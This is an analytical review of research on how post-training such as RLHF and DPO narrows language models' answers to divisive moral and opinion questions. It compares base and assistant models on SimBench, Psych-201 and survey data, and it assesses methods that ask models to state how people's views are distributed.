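The theoretical papers seem to disagree about the cause. Xiao and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximizing average reward and treats the penalty as only offsetting that goal's effect. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a proof that the penalty prevents mode collapse.

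I think the reward is the main cause of the narrowing, and Xiao and colleagues' own example shows why. If 51% of annotators prefer one answer and there is no penalty for moving away from the base model, the best strategy is to give that answer every time, because giving the other lowers the average reward. The penalty limits this, but Xiao and colleagues object that it does so by pulling the model towards the base model's probabilities, which may themselves be lopsided. If the base model splits 99/1 on a question that divides annotators evenly, the penalty preserves that split at any strength $\beta$.

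Before RLHF, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two small models from 2023 and 2022, often assigned one of two sampled replies to the same prompt a far higher probability than the other, perhaps because the probability of a text shrinks with its length. These are probabilities of individual texts, though. A moral position can be expressed in thousands of texts, so the total probabilities of two positions may be much more balanced.

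The proof that the penalty prevents collapse correctly shows that no answer's probability falls to zero. If the base model gives every answer some probability, multiplying by $e^{\beta r(y)}$ can't make any of them zero, but an answer's probability can still become too small to notice. In the 60/40 example, the minority answer at $\beta = 20$ appears about once in 5,000 runs. Skobelev and colleagues cite GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), who found that common rewards and penalties lead to concentrated answers even if one measures the KL divergence in the opposite direction.

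### Making the distribution the target

The result changes if training aims for the distribution of preferences instead of the highest reward. Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a bonus for spread, equal to the entropy in natural logarithms:

$$\max_\pi \sum_y \pi(y)\big[r(y)-\ln \pi(y)\big]$$

The solution is $\pi^*(y) = e^{r(y)}/\sum_{y'} e^{r(y')}$. With a reward gap of 0.405, this gives a 60/40 split. Xiao and colleagues prove that, under the Bradley–Terry assumptions, only a bonus of this form (apart from terms that don't affect the solution) reproduces the preferences. The ordinary KL penalty does so only if $\beta = 1$ and the base model gives all answers equal probability.

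Without the base model in the formula, the bonus also encourages the model to spread probability over nonsense, which makes up almost all possible strings of tokens. OPT-1.3B trained this way had a perplexity of about 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step. The researchers therefore kept the KL penalty for texts that the starting model finds improbable and applied the bonus only to the rest.

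At the best threshold for each setting, this version reduced the divergence between the models' choices and the reward model's preferences by 13% to 41%. Yet its output had lower entropy than that of ordinary RLHF in every setting. Matching preferences between pairs of texts evidently doesn't guarantee more varied text. The experiments didn't include moral questions, so they don't show how well the method would preserve moral disagreement.

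Paired comparisons also cannot always recover the distribution of people's first choices. In the example with three answers, the method would give "it depends" 43% and each of the other two 29%, although only 20% of people choose "it depends" first and 40% choose each of the others.

Dierking and colleagues let the developer choose a target mix of perspectives. They keep the reward and the KL penalty and add a second penalty, with weight $1/\eta$, for departing from that mix. If the target is 60/40 and $\eta = 1$, the majority answer in the example gets 68% at $\beta = 10$ instead of 98.9%, and it stays below 69.3% however large $\beta$ becomes. In their practical version, a language model rates the stance of each reply, and training compares the ratings pooled over many prompts with the target. In preliminary tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this moved the mix of stances closer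 to the target while the reward shaped answers on a different value. Dierking and colleagues consider the pooled target arguably more natural, but a model could meet it without varying its answer to any single dilemma.

### A preference for typical text

Annotators may also narrow the range of a model's answers even when they don't prefer the content of one answer over another. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe a typicality bias, in which people tend to favor text that is familiar and easy to process. They connect it with older findings in psychology, such as the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like things just because they have encountered them before.

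Text that people find familiar is often text that a base model finds probable. Zhang and colleagues therefore write the reward, apart from noise, as the true quality of an answer plus a bonus for its probability:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{base}}(y)$$

Putting this into the solution for RLHF gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{1+\alpha\beta}\, e^{\beta r_{\text{true}}(y)}$$

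If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, and the base model's probabilities are raised to the power $1+\alpha\beta$. Any $\alpha$ above zero makes the more typical answers more dominant. So even if annotators are evenly divided on the merits of a dilemma, the model can come to favor the answer that is more common in the training text.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, people tended to rate the more probable reply as more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with probabilities from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with those from GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07.

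An $\alpha$ of 0.57 would turn a 60/40 split between equally good answers into 65/35 at $\beta = 1$ and 94/6 at $\beta = 10$. These percentages are rough illustrations rather than predictions, because Zhang and colleagues fitted $\alpha$ to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole text. Helpfulness ratings also may not be on the same scale as Bradley–Terry rewards.

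I would also be careful about calling the whole effect a bias. Two equally correct replies can differ in clarity or completeness, and the clearer one may well be more probable, so part of the measured $\alpha$ could be a reasonable preference for better writing. The test also concerns general helpfulness, so it doesn't establish how much typicality affects judgments about which moral position to take. Still, if annotators everywhere prefer familiar replies, that would help explain why different companies' training strengthens the leanings their base models acquire from similar text.

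As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, which means prompting a model for several answers with a probability for each. In creative writing, this recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity, which suggests that post-training made many less typical texts unlikely by default but left the model able to write them. The probabilities may not be essential, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that simply asking for all the answers worked about as well or better.

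### Narrowing that developers want

Some minority answers should disappear. If a user asks for advice on tormenting a classmate, 5% of a base model's replies might go along with it because some web text does. If 99% of annotators prefer a refusal, then even at $\beta = 1$ the model complies only about once in 1,900 runs, and at $\beta = 3$ about once in 18 million. Dierking and colleagues describe this sort of narrowing as the intended effect of post-training, which is meant to make good behavior reliable. A fixed default can also be useful on matters of taste, and they give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan.

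A $\beta$ of 3 would leave 16% for the minority answer in the 60/40 example, so refusing cruelty doesn't by itself require near-unanimous answers to other questions. Minority answers are harder to preserve where annotators make mistakes. If a base model produces two replies to a medical question equally often, and 20% of annotators miss an error in one of them, a developer needs a $\beta$ of about 5 to get the correct reply 99.9% of the time. The same $\beta$ turns a 60/40 moral disagreement into 92/8.

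The reward model can't separate these cases using the votes alone, because an 80/20 split produces the same scores whether one annotator in five overlooked an error or has different values. Xiao and colleagues therefore say that a model needs to match the distribution of preferences only on prompts without a single correct answer, and Dierking and colleagues use a language model to pick out the prompts to which their target applies. Both approaches need a judgment, beyond the preference counts, about which questions are open to reasonable disagreement.

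## Base models compared with their post-trained versions

If researchers ask a base model and its post-trained version the same questions and measure the answers in the same way, any difference comes from post-training. Using the same method for both is difficult because only the post-trained model can reliably follow an instruction such as "estimate what percentage of people would say Yes".

### Predicting how a population splits

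Hu and colleagues tested 45 models on the 20 datasets of SimBench, including 13 pairs of a base model and its assistant. The prompt tells the model that it is a group of people with shared characteristics, for example American workers on a crowdsourcing site. The researchers then compare the model's response distribution with that of the real group, using the score

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{TV(P,Q)}{\overline{TV(P,U)}}\right)$$

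Here $P$ is the human distribution, $Q$ is the model's, and $U$ gives every option an equal share. The bar is an average over all questions in the dataset, which avoids dividing by zero when people split evenly on a question. A perfect match scores 100, a model that always gives equal shares averages 0, and a worse model scores below zero. In the larger of SimBench's two parts, equal shares differ from the human answers by 0.335 on average. If people split 60/40 on a question there, a model that splits 98/2 differs by 0.38 and scores −13, while one that splits 70/30 differs by 0.10 and scores 70.

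Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scored highest overall, at 40.8. The best base model, OLMo-2-32B, scored 15.9, and ten of the 45 models scored below zero. All of these models are now several generations old.

The effect of post-training depended on how much people disagreed, which Hu and colleagues measured by normalized entropy (entropy divided by its maximum for that number of options). Where people nearly agreed, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank almost linearly as disagreement rose (a correlation of −0.94 across groups of questions) and reached zero near a normalized entropy of 0.8. Above that, post-training lowered the score.

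For a yes-or-no question, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a 76/24 split. A dilemma that splits people 60/40 has an entropy of 0.97, which is in the range where post-training makes the predictions worse. The footbridge dilemma splits people 83/17, so its entropy is 0.66, in the range where post-training improves them.

The advantage of base models on divisive questions may come partly from having learned little about them. When people split evenly, any model that spreads its probability evenly will match them, whether or not it has learned anything about the question. Most of the base models scored between 0 and 16 overall, so they did only a little better than giving every answer equal probability.

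### Two ways of reading the answers

Hu and colleagues read the probabilities of the answer letters for base models, but asked assistants to estimate the percentage of the group that would choose each option. They did this because, when they tried both methods on assistants, the stated percentages matched people better for every model, and letter probabilities often scored far below zero.

That choice measures each kind of model by the method that suits it best, but the comparison then varies both the model and the method. An assistant can estimate that people split 60/40 and still answer Yes itself in 98% of runs. The crossover at 0.8 therefore compares a base model's own answers with an assistant's estimate of other people's. Using letter probabilities for both would have made post-training look considerably more harmful, so SimBench probably understates how much post-training narrows a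 model's own answers.

The same problem affects the paper's causal analysis, which splits the effect of post-training on the score into a direct effect and an effect through the entropy of the model's predictions. One regression estimates that post-training lowers this entropy by 0.11. Another estimates that post-training adds 6.46 points to the score when entropy is held constant, and that each unit of entropy adds 15.60 points. Multiplying the drop in entropy by its effect on the score gives a loss of 1.74 points (calculated from unrounded figures), so the total effect of post-training is a gain of 4.72 points. Both regressions control for the dataset, the model family and how much people disagreed.

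Hu and colleagues attribute the 6.46 points to better instruction-following. But in this analysis every assistant stated percentages and no base model did, so the figure also includes any effect of the change in method. The 1.74 points reflect narrower estimates, which may have little to do with how varied the assistant's own verdicts are. The regression also assumes that extra entropy helps equally on every question, although the crossover suggests that it helps mainly where people disagree. The analysis supports the claim that post-training has both a helpful and a harmful effect, but the sizes of these effects are much less certain.

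### Predicting one person's next response

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used the same method for base and post-trained models. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. In one experiment, people press one key if a string such as "seaplane" is an English word and another key if it isn't. The model reads the transcript up to each response, and the researchers record the probability it assigns to the person's actual response.

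Each model's score is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to people's actual responses, so lower scores mean better predictions. The base model Qwen2.5-72B had the best score of all the models tested, 1.557, which corresponds to giving the person's actual response a probability of about 21%.

In almost every direct comparison, the base model predicted people better than its post-trained version. The researchers report the differences as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The average d was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models that developers had extended to process images. These differences are slight, since psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, but they appear in all three model families and across different prompt formats.

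Extra reasoning didn't help much on SimBench either. When Hu and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a reasoning budget of 4,000 tokens, its score fell from 40.8 to 39.5. The score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose only from 27.8 to 29.0 when it was set to reason harder.

The gap has grown in Alibaba's Qwen family. For instruction-tuned models, d was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved with each generation, so they don't explain the increase. But the trend covers only one company's models, and developers change many parts of post-training at once, so it doesn't show which change was responsible.

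### Why sharper probabilities are only part of the loss

Post-training might hurt these predictions just by making the model too sure of its top answer. Binz and colleagues tested this by looking at accuracy, which counts how often the model's most probable response is the one the person gave. Suppose that people split 60/40 in favor of Yes:

| Model's probability of Yes | Average negative log-probability | Accuracy |
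|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.67 | 60% |
| 98% | 1.58 | 60% |
| 2% | 2.36 | 40% |

Raising the predicted probability of Yes from 60% to 98% makes the predictions much worse by the logarithmic measure but leaves accuracy unchanged, because Yes is still the most probable answer. Accuracy falls only if a different answer becomes the most probable. Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models were less accurate, so post-training must also have changed the most probable response in some cases. This is consistent with the mathematics of RLHF, in which strong training can reverse a base model's preference as well as sharpen it. We can't tell from this result how much of the loss comes from sharpening and how much from reversals.

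It is unclear how far this applies to moral questions. The gap appeared in every domain of Psych-201 but was largest in psycholinguistics and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn human errors from text and that reasoning training replaces these errors with correct answers. Developers would want that change, but it has no obvious equivalent for moral dilemmas that have no agreed answer.

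Binz and colleagues also tried persona prompting by prefacing each transcript with interview-style questions and answers about the participant's age, gender, nationality, education and sometimes clinical diagnosis. These details made almost no difference to how well a model predicted a particular person (d ranged from −0.02 to 0.02). On SimBench, the five best models scored 1 to 5 points lower when predicting a specific group than when predicting the general population on the same questions, and the drop was largest (almost 10 points) for groups defined by religious practice.

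### Training a model toward one side

Companies train their models for many goals at once, so comparisons of released models can't isolate the effect of a one-sided training signal. Dierking and colleagues (October 2026) trained models themselves. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday questions built on the psychologist Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of culture. Each question offers two reasonable actions, one for each end of a dimension. In a question about uncertainty, for instance, the choices are to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open.

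The researchers trained a separate copy of each model toward each end of each dimension, twelve copies in all. They trained on 1,417 questions and tested on 1,536 others. They put every question about work and family in the test set to see whether the effect spread to new topics. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, RLHF on Llama-3.1, and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini.

The researchers measured the model's default answer, steerability and recognition at several points during training. The default answer is the action the model favors when the prompt names no perspective. Steerability is the share of questions on which the model follows both an instruction to answer from one end of the dimension and an instruction to answer from the other. Recognition is the share on which it correctly identifies which action expresses each end, without having to endorse either. They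 showed the options in both orders and averaged the probabilities, which removes most of the model's preference for options in a particular position.

| Llama-3.1 on held-out questions | Before training | After one-sided fine-tuning | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default answer on the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |

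The 50% in the first row follows from the setup, because one copy was trained in each direction on each dimension. The default shifted within a small fraction of the first pass through the training data, and steerability then declined as training continued. The results were nearly the same for work and family questions, which the models had never trained on.

Free-text answers changed less. The researchers removed the options and had another model rate each reply from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. When Llama-3.1 was told to argue for the side opposed to its training, its rating was about 6.3 before post-training and 5.1 after. The post-trained model almost never picked the opposing option from a list, but it could still argue for that side in its own words, though less firmly. The multiple-choice figure of 0.9% therefore greatly overstates the loss for someone who chats with an assistant.

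### Failing to recognize a view and declining to express it

A model might not follow an instruction to answer from a particular view because it can't identify which answer fits that view, or because it can but gives its usual answer anyway. In most of the steering failures in these experiments, the model also failed to identify the answer that fit the view. On a smaller group of questions, it identified that answer but steering still failed.

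Dierking and colleagues then fine-tuned the fully trained Llama-3.1 copies only on questions about which action matches which perspective. Steerability returned to 95%, while the default mostly stayed the same (last column of the table). A developer could therefore keep a firm default and still restore the model's ability to answer from another perspective.

The repair has some weak points. The recognition questions and the steering instructions use similar wording, so the model may have transferred a skill between two nearly identical tasks. In seven of the twelve repaired copies, the answer letters together received less than 20% of the probability, although steerability also averaged 95% in the other five, where they received at least half. One copy, trained toward short-term thinking, largely lost its trained default, which fell to 35%.

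A repeat of the experiment used Pew survey questions, with the majority positions of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans as the two sides. After one-sided training, steerability fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. So the two measures don't always fall together, as they did on the cultural questions.

### How much pressure it takes

The RLHF runs partly test the theory that a majority among annotators becomes near-unanimity in the model. Dierking and colleagues trained reward models on preferences that all favored one side, and on sets with 25% or 45% of the labels reversed. With the weakest penalty for moving away from the starting model ($\beta = 1000$), the default answer fell on the majority side 92% of the time with unanimous labels, 93% with a 75/25 split and 70% with a 55/45 split.

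The dissenting labels were spread across questions, though, with only one label per question. This let the reward model treat them as mistakes and learn the majority's rule. Annotators who disagree about the same question would pose a somewhat different problem.

When $\beta$ was 20 or less, the default usually stayed on the side the starting model had favored. These results are the least reliable, because at $\beta = 10$ the two answer letters together received only 13% of the probability. In free text, the loss of steerability tracked the length of training, not $\beta$, and the models trained at $\beta = 10$ ended up less steerable than those trained at $\beta = 1000$.

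The difference between a model's default answer and its steerability was clearest under DPO. The default moved almost completely to the trained side at every setting, but steerability stayed above 80% at $\beta = 0.5$ and fell below 25% at $\beta = 20$. A uniform default answer is therefore poor evidence that a model has lost the other views.

These experiments show that a one-sided signal is enough to produce a uniform default with any of the three methods. They can't determine how much of the uniformity in a commercial assistant came about this way, because GPT-4.1 mini had already been through OpenAI's post-training, each configuration was run only once, and no company trains a model on individualism alone.

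### Which stage does the narrowing

SimBench includes versions of OLMo-2, an open model family, from several stages of post-training:

| Size of OLMo-2 | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Finished assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 | −21.4 |
| 13 billion | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered the score at every size, but the measurement also changed at that step, from letter probabilities to stated percentages. The later columns all use percentages, so they can be compared with one another. DPO raised the score by 30 points in the 13-billion-parameter model and by 8.5 in the largest, and lowered it by 8 in the smallest. A higher score after DPO may come from a model following instructions better and so giving more sensible percentages, rather than from more varied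 answers.

Studies of text diversity also disagree about which training stage reduces it. Skobelev and colleagues cite Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), who found the largest loss during supervised fine-tuning in some model families and during DPO in others. They also cite Kirk and colleagues (2024), who found that RLHF made summaries less varied but did not meaningfully change the diversity of answers to general instructions. The training data and the kind of task seem to matter at least as much as the method.

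### Training that restores the spread

Training after the base stage doesn't necessarily make a model less human-like. Centaur is a version of Llama-3.1-70B fine-tuned on Psych-101, an earlier and smaller collection of psychology experiments. Binz and colleagues tested it on experiments that weren't in its training data, and it predicted people's behavior better than its base model did (d = 0.28, standard error 0.10). On SimBench, Centaur scored 8.5 and its base model 1.2. The ordinary assistant built from the same base scored 16.6 because it did very well on questions where people agree. Centaur kept more of the base model's strength on questions that divide people.

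Fine-tuning on human answers can also make an assistant's answers about as varied as people's. In survey experiments with four small assistants, Skobelev and colleagues used a ratio that equals 1 when two of a model's answers match as often as two people's. One assistant, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to 1, but a small amount of fine-tuning raised its ratio to 2.2 on the American General Social Survey. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four assistants stayed within 10% of 1 on all three surveys.

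The researchers also had the same models write computer programs and compared the structure of those programs with that of human solutions. Programs from both Qwen models were more varied than people's, with the lowest ratio at 0.74, while those from both Gemma models were less varied, with the highest at 1.64. Fine-tuning on human programs moved all four ratios toward 1. The survey experiments showed no comparable excess diversity. Because all four models were already assistants, none of these results separate the effect of post-training from that of the base stage.

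Training on survey answers doesn't produce a helpful assistant, so other methods try to preserve diversity while still rewarding good answers. One is stance-distribution matching, the name that Dierking and colleagues give to their penalty for departing from a developer's target mix of perspectives. In theory, the best solution leaves the replies within each perspective as RLHF would make them and changes only how often each perspective $s$ appears:

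$$p(s) \propto p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)^{1-\alpha}\, q(s)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\beta}{\beta+\eta}$$

Here $q$ is the developer's target, and $\eta$ sets how loosely the model has to follow it. In the experiments $\beta$ was 100 and $\eta$ was 1, so $\alpha$ was 0.99 and the target had nearly all the weight.

The program keeps a tally of roughly the last 256 stance ratings, each from 1 to 7. A reply earns credit equal to the natural logarithm of the ratio between its rating's target share and that rating's current share in the tally. If the target share is 25%, the credit is +0.92 when the current share is 10% and −0.69 when it is 50%. Two preliminary tests moved the mix of stances closer to its target. In one of them, the reward favored competition and success, and the target was a spread of views about authority.

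Dierking and colleagues also cite *Spectrum Tuning* by Sorensen and colleagues (2026), which found that released assistants were less steerable than their base models across a broad set of tasks. Sorensen and colleagues change the post-training procedure, aiming to cover a wider range of answers and keep the model steerable.

### Narrowing before post-training

Some narrowing can arise in a model that has never been through post-training. Skobelev and colleagues trained thousands of tiny language models from scratch on an artificial language whose true probabilities they knew. Most of these models repeated themselves more often than the language did. The researchers trace this to three terms. If $p$ is the true distribution, $b$ is the average error of the trained models, and $C$ is the true probability that two draws match, the expected ratio is

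$$E[R] = 1 + \frac{1}{C}\Big[\text{variance} + \lVert b\rVert^2 + 2\,p\cdot b\Big]$$

The variance measures how much the learned probabilities differ between training runs. It can't be negative, and neither can the squared error. Only the last term can push the ratio below 1, which happens when models assign too little probability to the common answers.

To see why limited data has this effect, suppose the true split is 60/40 and a model learns it from ten examples. The model's estimate is right on average, but individual estimates scatter around 60%, and the lopsided ones add more matches than the more even ones remove. Two answers drawn from the true split match 52% of the time, while two drawn from the model match 56.8% of the time on average, a ratio of 1.09. The effect would be modest even for a question that appears only ten times in the training text, and it shrinks as examples accumulate,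 so it can't turn a 60/40 split into 98/2.

SimBench gives a rough idea of the narrowing in real base models. Hu and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the distance between a model's answers and people's from the model, the dataset and the level of human disagreement. For two-option Moral Machine questions that divide people evenly, its coefficients imply a distance of about 0.20 (a 70/30 split) for the base version of Qwen2.5-72B and 0.27 (77/23) for the assistant's stated percentages. The regression explains only 17% of the variation, so these figures are imprecise. The base model's 70/30 split may also come partly from a preference for one answer letter rather than a moral preference.

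### How much of the narrowing comes from post-training

No study has measured the response distributions of a base model and its assistant, by the same method, on a set of moral dilemmas with good human samples. Any estimate of post-training's share has to combine figures from different experiments. The base model's 70/30 can serve as one point, and the agreement of at least 91% that Taubenfeld and colleagues found within assistants, on scenarios that split their annotators evenly, can serve as another:

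| Measure | People (50/50) | Base model (70/30) | Assistant (91/9) | Share of the narrowing after the base stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 51% |
| Variance | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 76% |
| Entropy | 1.00 bits | 0.88 bits | 0.44 bits | 79% |

These columns come from different models and questions, so the percentages could easily be off by 20 points or more. If a preference for certain letters inflates the base model's figure, the true share attributed to post-training is higher. Changing only the measure moves that share from about half to almost four-fifths.

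Post-training is therefore probably responsible for more than half of the uniformity in an assistant's repeated answers to questions that divide people. The controlled experiments make this more credible, since they deliberately produced the same uniformity in models that started out balanced on average. The evidence doesn't support an estimate of how much post-training determines which answer is most common. The falling accuracy on Psych-201 suggests that post-training sometimes changes the most common answer, but an assistant's answers alone don't show whether post-training created a tendency or strengthened one already in the base model.

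## Asking a model to predict how people disagree

Hu and colleagues found that assistants' estimates of how a group would answer matched people's answers better than the assistants' own answer probabilities did. A model's ability to estimate how people's answers vary is therefore separate from its ability to give varied answers. Researchers who want to know how a population divides can ask the model what share of people would choose each option, instead of asking it the same question repeatedly and counting its answers. This resembles verbalized sampling, except that the percentages describe people's answers instead of the model's own possible replies.

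In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told models the probability that a biased coin would land heads and asked them to simulate a flip. The models' token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the stated probabilities. Models did much better when they wrote out 30 flips in a row or gave the probability as a number.

The same happened with opinions on politics, world affairs and books. GPT-4's stated percentages had an average total variation distance of 0.229 from the real answers of various groups. The distance was 0.278 for a sequence of 30 simulated answers and 0.550 for token probabilities. Giving every option an equal share would have done better than token probabilities, with a distance of 0.363. Part of the gap between 0.229 and 0.278 is sampling noise, because even 30 draws from the true human distribution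 would be 0.115 away from it. The models in this experiment date from 2024 or earlier, but *BehaviorBench* (2026) found the same advantage for stated distributions in most general-purpose models.

Centaur, a Llama model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, was one exception. It ranked second when the researchers sampled individual answers from it and last when they asked it to describe the population. So a model can also give varied, human-like answers without being able to describe how people vary.

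### Predicting ratings of 144 moral scenarios

Dillion and colleagues tested stated distributions on moral questions in June 2026. Their 727 participants matched the American population in ethnicity, gender and age. Half of the 144 scenarios came from earlier studies. The other half were new versions that changed, for example, how much harm an act caused or whether it was intentional. The researchers compared five ways of predicting how people's ratings would spread over the scale from −4 to 4:

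- Repeated sampling collects 500 ratings from the model at temperature 1.
- Stated proportions are the model's estimates of the share of people who would choose each of the nine ratings.
- The mean-and-SD method asks for the average rating and the standard deviation, and the researchers turn these into a bell curve.
- The expanded method also asks how lopsided the ratings are, how heavy their tails are, and whether they have two peaks.
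- The hybrid averages the stated proportions with the shares from the mean-and-SD method.

Each cell below gives the total variation distance from the human ratings, followed by the earth mover's distance in scale points.

| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 | Qwen-3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 0.65 / 1.43 | 0.61 / 1.18 | 0.54 / 1.10 | 0.63 / 1.16 |
| Stated proportions | 0.47 / 1.61 | 0.38 / 1.13 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.55 / 1.92 |
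| Mean and SD | 0.32 / 0.72 | 0.34 / 0.79 | 0.30 / 0.65 | 0.37 / 1.02 |
| Expanded | 0.46 / 0.82 | 0.46 / 1.00 | 0.40 / 0.74 | 0.43 / 0.86 |
| Hybrid | 0.35 / 1.03 | 0.31 / 0.81 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.39 / 1.15 |

For GPT-5, the newest of the four models, stating proportions halved the distance from human responses compared with repeated sampling, and the hybrid method did equally well. The older GPT-3.5 did best when it gave only a mean and a standard deviation. For GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-3-32B, the best method depends on the measure of distance.

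Stated proportions were sometimes better than repeated sampling by total variation distance but worse by earth mover's distance, as happened with GPT-3.5 and Qwen-3-32B. A spread-out estimate overlaps with people's ratings more than a narrow spike does, which lowers the total variation distance. But earth mover's distance also depends on how far the answers must move along the scale to match those ratings, so it rises if much of the estimate lies at the wrong end.

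Qwen-3-32B also had trouble with the format. The researchers asked for nine probabilities that add up to one and reran any prompt that failed, but they got usable proportions for only 81 of the 144 scenarios. The mean-and-SD method worked for 132. On the 73 scenarios where all five methods worked, Qwen's stated proportions had an earth mover's distance of 1.95, compared with 1.10 for repeated sampling, so missing output doesn't explain the poor results.

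The difference of 0.23 points between two halves of the human sample implies that roughly 90 people rated each scenario. With that many ratings spread over nine options, even a perfect prediction would have a total variation distance of about 0.09. GPT-5's distance of 0.27 is a large improvement on repeated sampling, but still about three times that minimum.

### From a mean and standard deviation to a distribution

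To turn a stated mean and standard deviation into shares, Dillion and colleagues used a bell curve cut off at the ends of the scale. They drew 1,000 values from it and rounded each to the nearest rating. If $\mu$ is the stated mean, $\sigma$ is the stated standard deviation, and values between $l_k$ and $u_k$ round to rating $k$, the expected share for that rating is

$$p_k = \frac{\Phi\left(\frac{u_k-\mu}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\left(\frac{l_k-\mu}{\sigma}\right)}{\Phi\left(\frac{4-\mu}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\left(\frac{-4-\mu}{\sigma}\right)}$$

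where $\Phi$ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. Suppose a model predicts a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 2 for reading a partner's messages. Values from −2.5 to −1.5 round to −2, so the share for −2 is (0.401 − 0.227) / (0.994 − 0.067), or 19%. The first row of the table gives all nine shares.

| Rating | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
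| Predicted from mean −1, SD 2 | 4% | 13% | 19% | 21% | 19% | 13% | 7% | 3% | 1% |
| Predicted from mean 0, SD 3 | 4% | 10% | 13% | 15% | 16% | 15% | 13% | 10% | 4% |
| People split between −3 and 3 | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

Cutting off the curve makes the predicted answers less spread out than the model estimated. The shares in the first row have a mean of −0.76 and a standard deviation of 1.74. Shares at the ends of the scale shrink the most, because only values between −4 and −3.5 round to −4, a range half as wide as the one that rounds to −3. The method will therefore tend to understate how many people call an act extremely immoral.

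The bigger problem arises when people split into two opposing groups. In the last row, half of them rate an act −3 and half rate it 3, so the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 3. A model that estimates both numbers perfectly produces the middle row, which puts only 20% of people at −3 or 3, although everyone chose one of those ratings. The total variation distance between the two rows is 0.80.

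Stated proportions can represent two camps directly. The expanded method can too, since it asks where the peaks are and how many people belong to each. But its total variation distance averaged 0.44 across the four models, compared with 0.33 for the mean-and-SD method. It had little opportunity to help, because the human standard deviation averaged about 1.3 to 1.4, so most scenarios can't have split people between opposite ends of the scale. The longer prompt may also have made its estimates worse, since models estimated the standard deviation better when it was the only question.

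### Family values in 32 countries

The comparison on moral scenarios is flawed because the model gave its own rating of how ethical an act was in repeated sampling, but predicted how people would rate it under the other prompts. This difference could account for some of the advantage of stated distributions.

Dillion and colleagues avoided this in their second experiment, which used 38 items on family values from the International Social Survey Programme. The survey has nationally representative samples, with at least 1,000 people as the minimum for each country. For repeated sampling, the prompt told the model to answer as one randomly selected participant. These are the total variation distances for the 36 items with fixed answer options, with all countries combined:

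| Method | GPT-4.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Persona prompting | not tested | 0.37 |
| Expanded | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Mean and SD | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Hybrid | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Stated proportions | 0.13 | 0.24 |

Repeated sampling did badly even though the instruction described exactly the random draw the researchers wanted. This result is the clearest evidence that a model can predict how people disagree and still fail to reproduce that disagreement in its own answers.

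The hybrid had a slightly lower earth mover's distance than stated proportions for both models. It was also the best method in 21 of the 32 countries for GPT-4.1 and in 26 for Llama. Predictions were less accurate for single countries than for the combined sample. GPT-4.1's total variation distance, using the best method for each country, ranged from 0.15 in India to 0.32 in Taiwan.

People aren't especially good at this task either. Meister and colleagues had crowd workers estimate how different American groups would answer the political and book questions. The workers' average distance was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated percentages. The researchers don't find the comparison reassuring, because nobody would trust a survey that asked participants to guess what other people think.

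### Estimates that are too even

Stated distributions overstate how much people disagree, whereas repeated answers understate it. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared token probabilities with stated percentages on the World Values Survey. Three open assistants were each told to respond as a typical person from one of 66 countries and regions. Normalized entropy, which is higher when answers are more evenly spread, averaged 0.77 for people, 0.83 to 0.87 for the stated percentages, and 0.17 to 0.51 for the token probabilities.

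The stated percentages matched people better overall because their spread was closer to that of people's answers, but they were no better at identifying the most popular answer. Liu and colleagues scored each top answer by how close it was to people's top answer on the rating scale, with 1 for an exact match. The scores were 0.77 to 0.81 for stated percentages and 0.75 to 0.81 for token probabilities.

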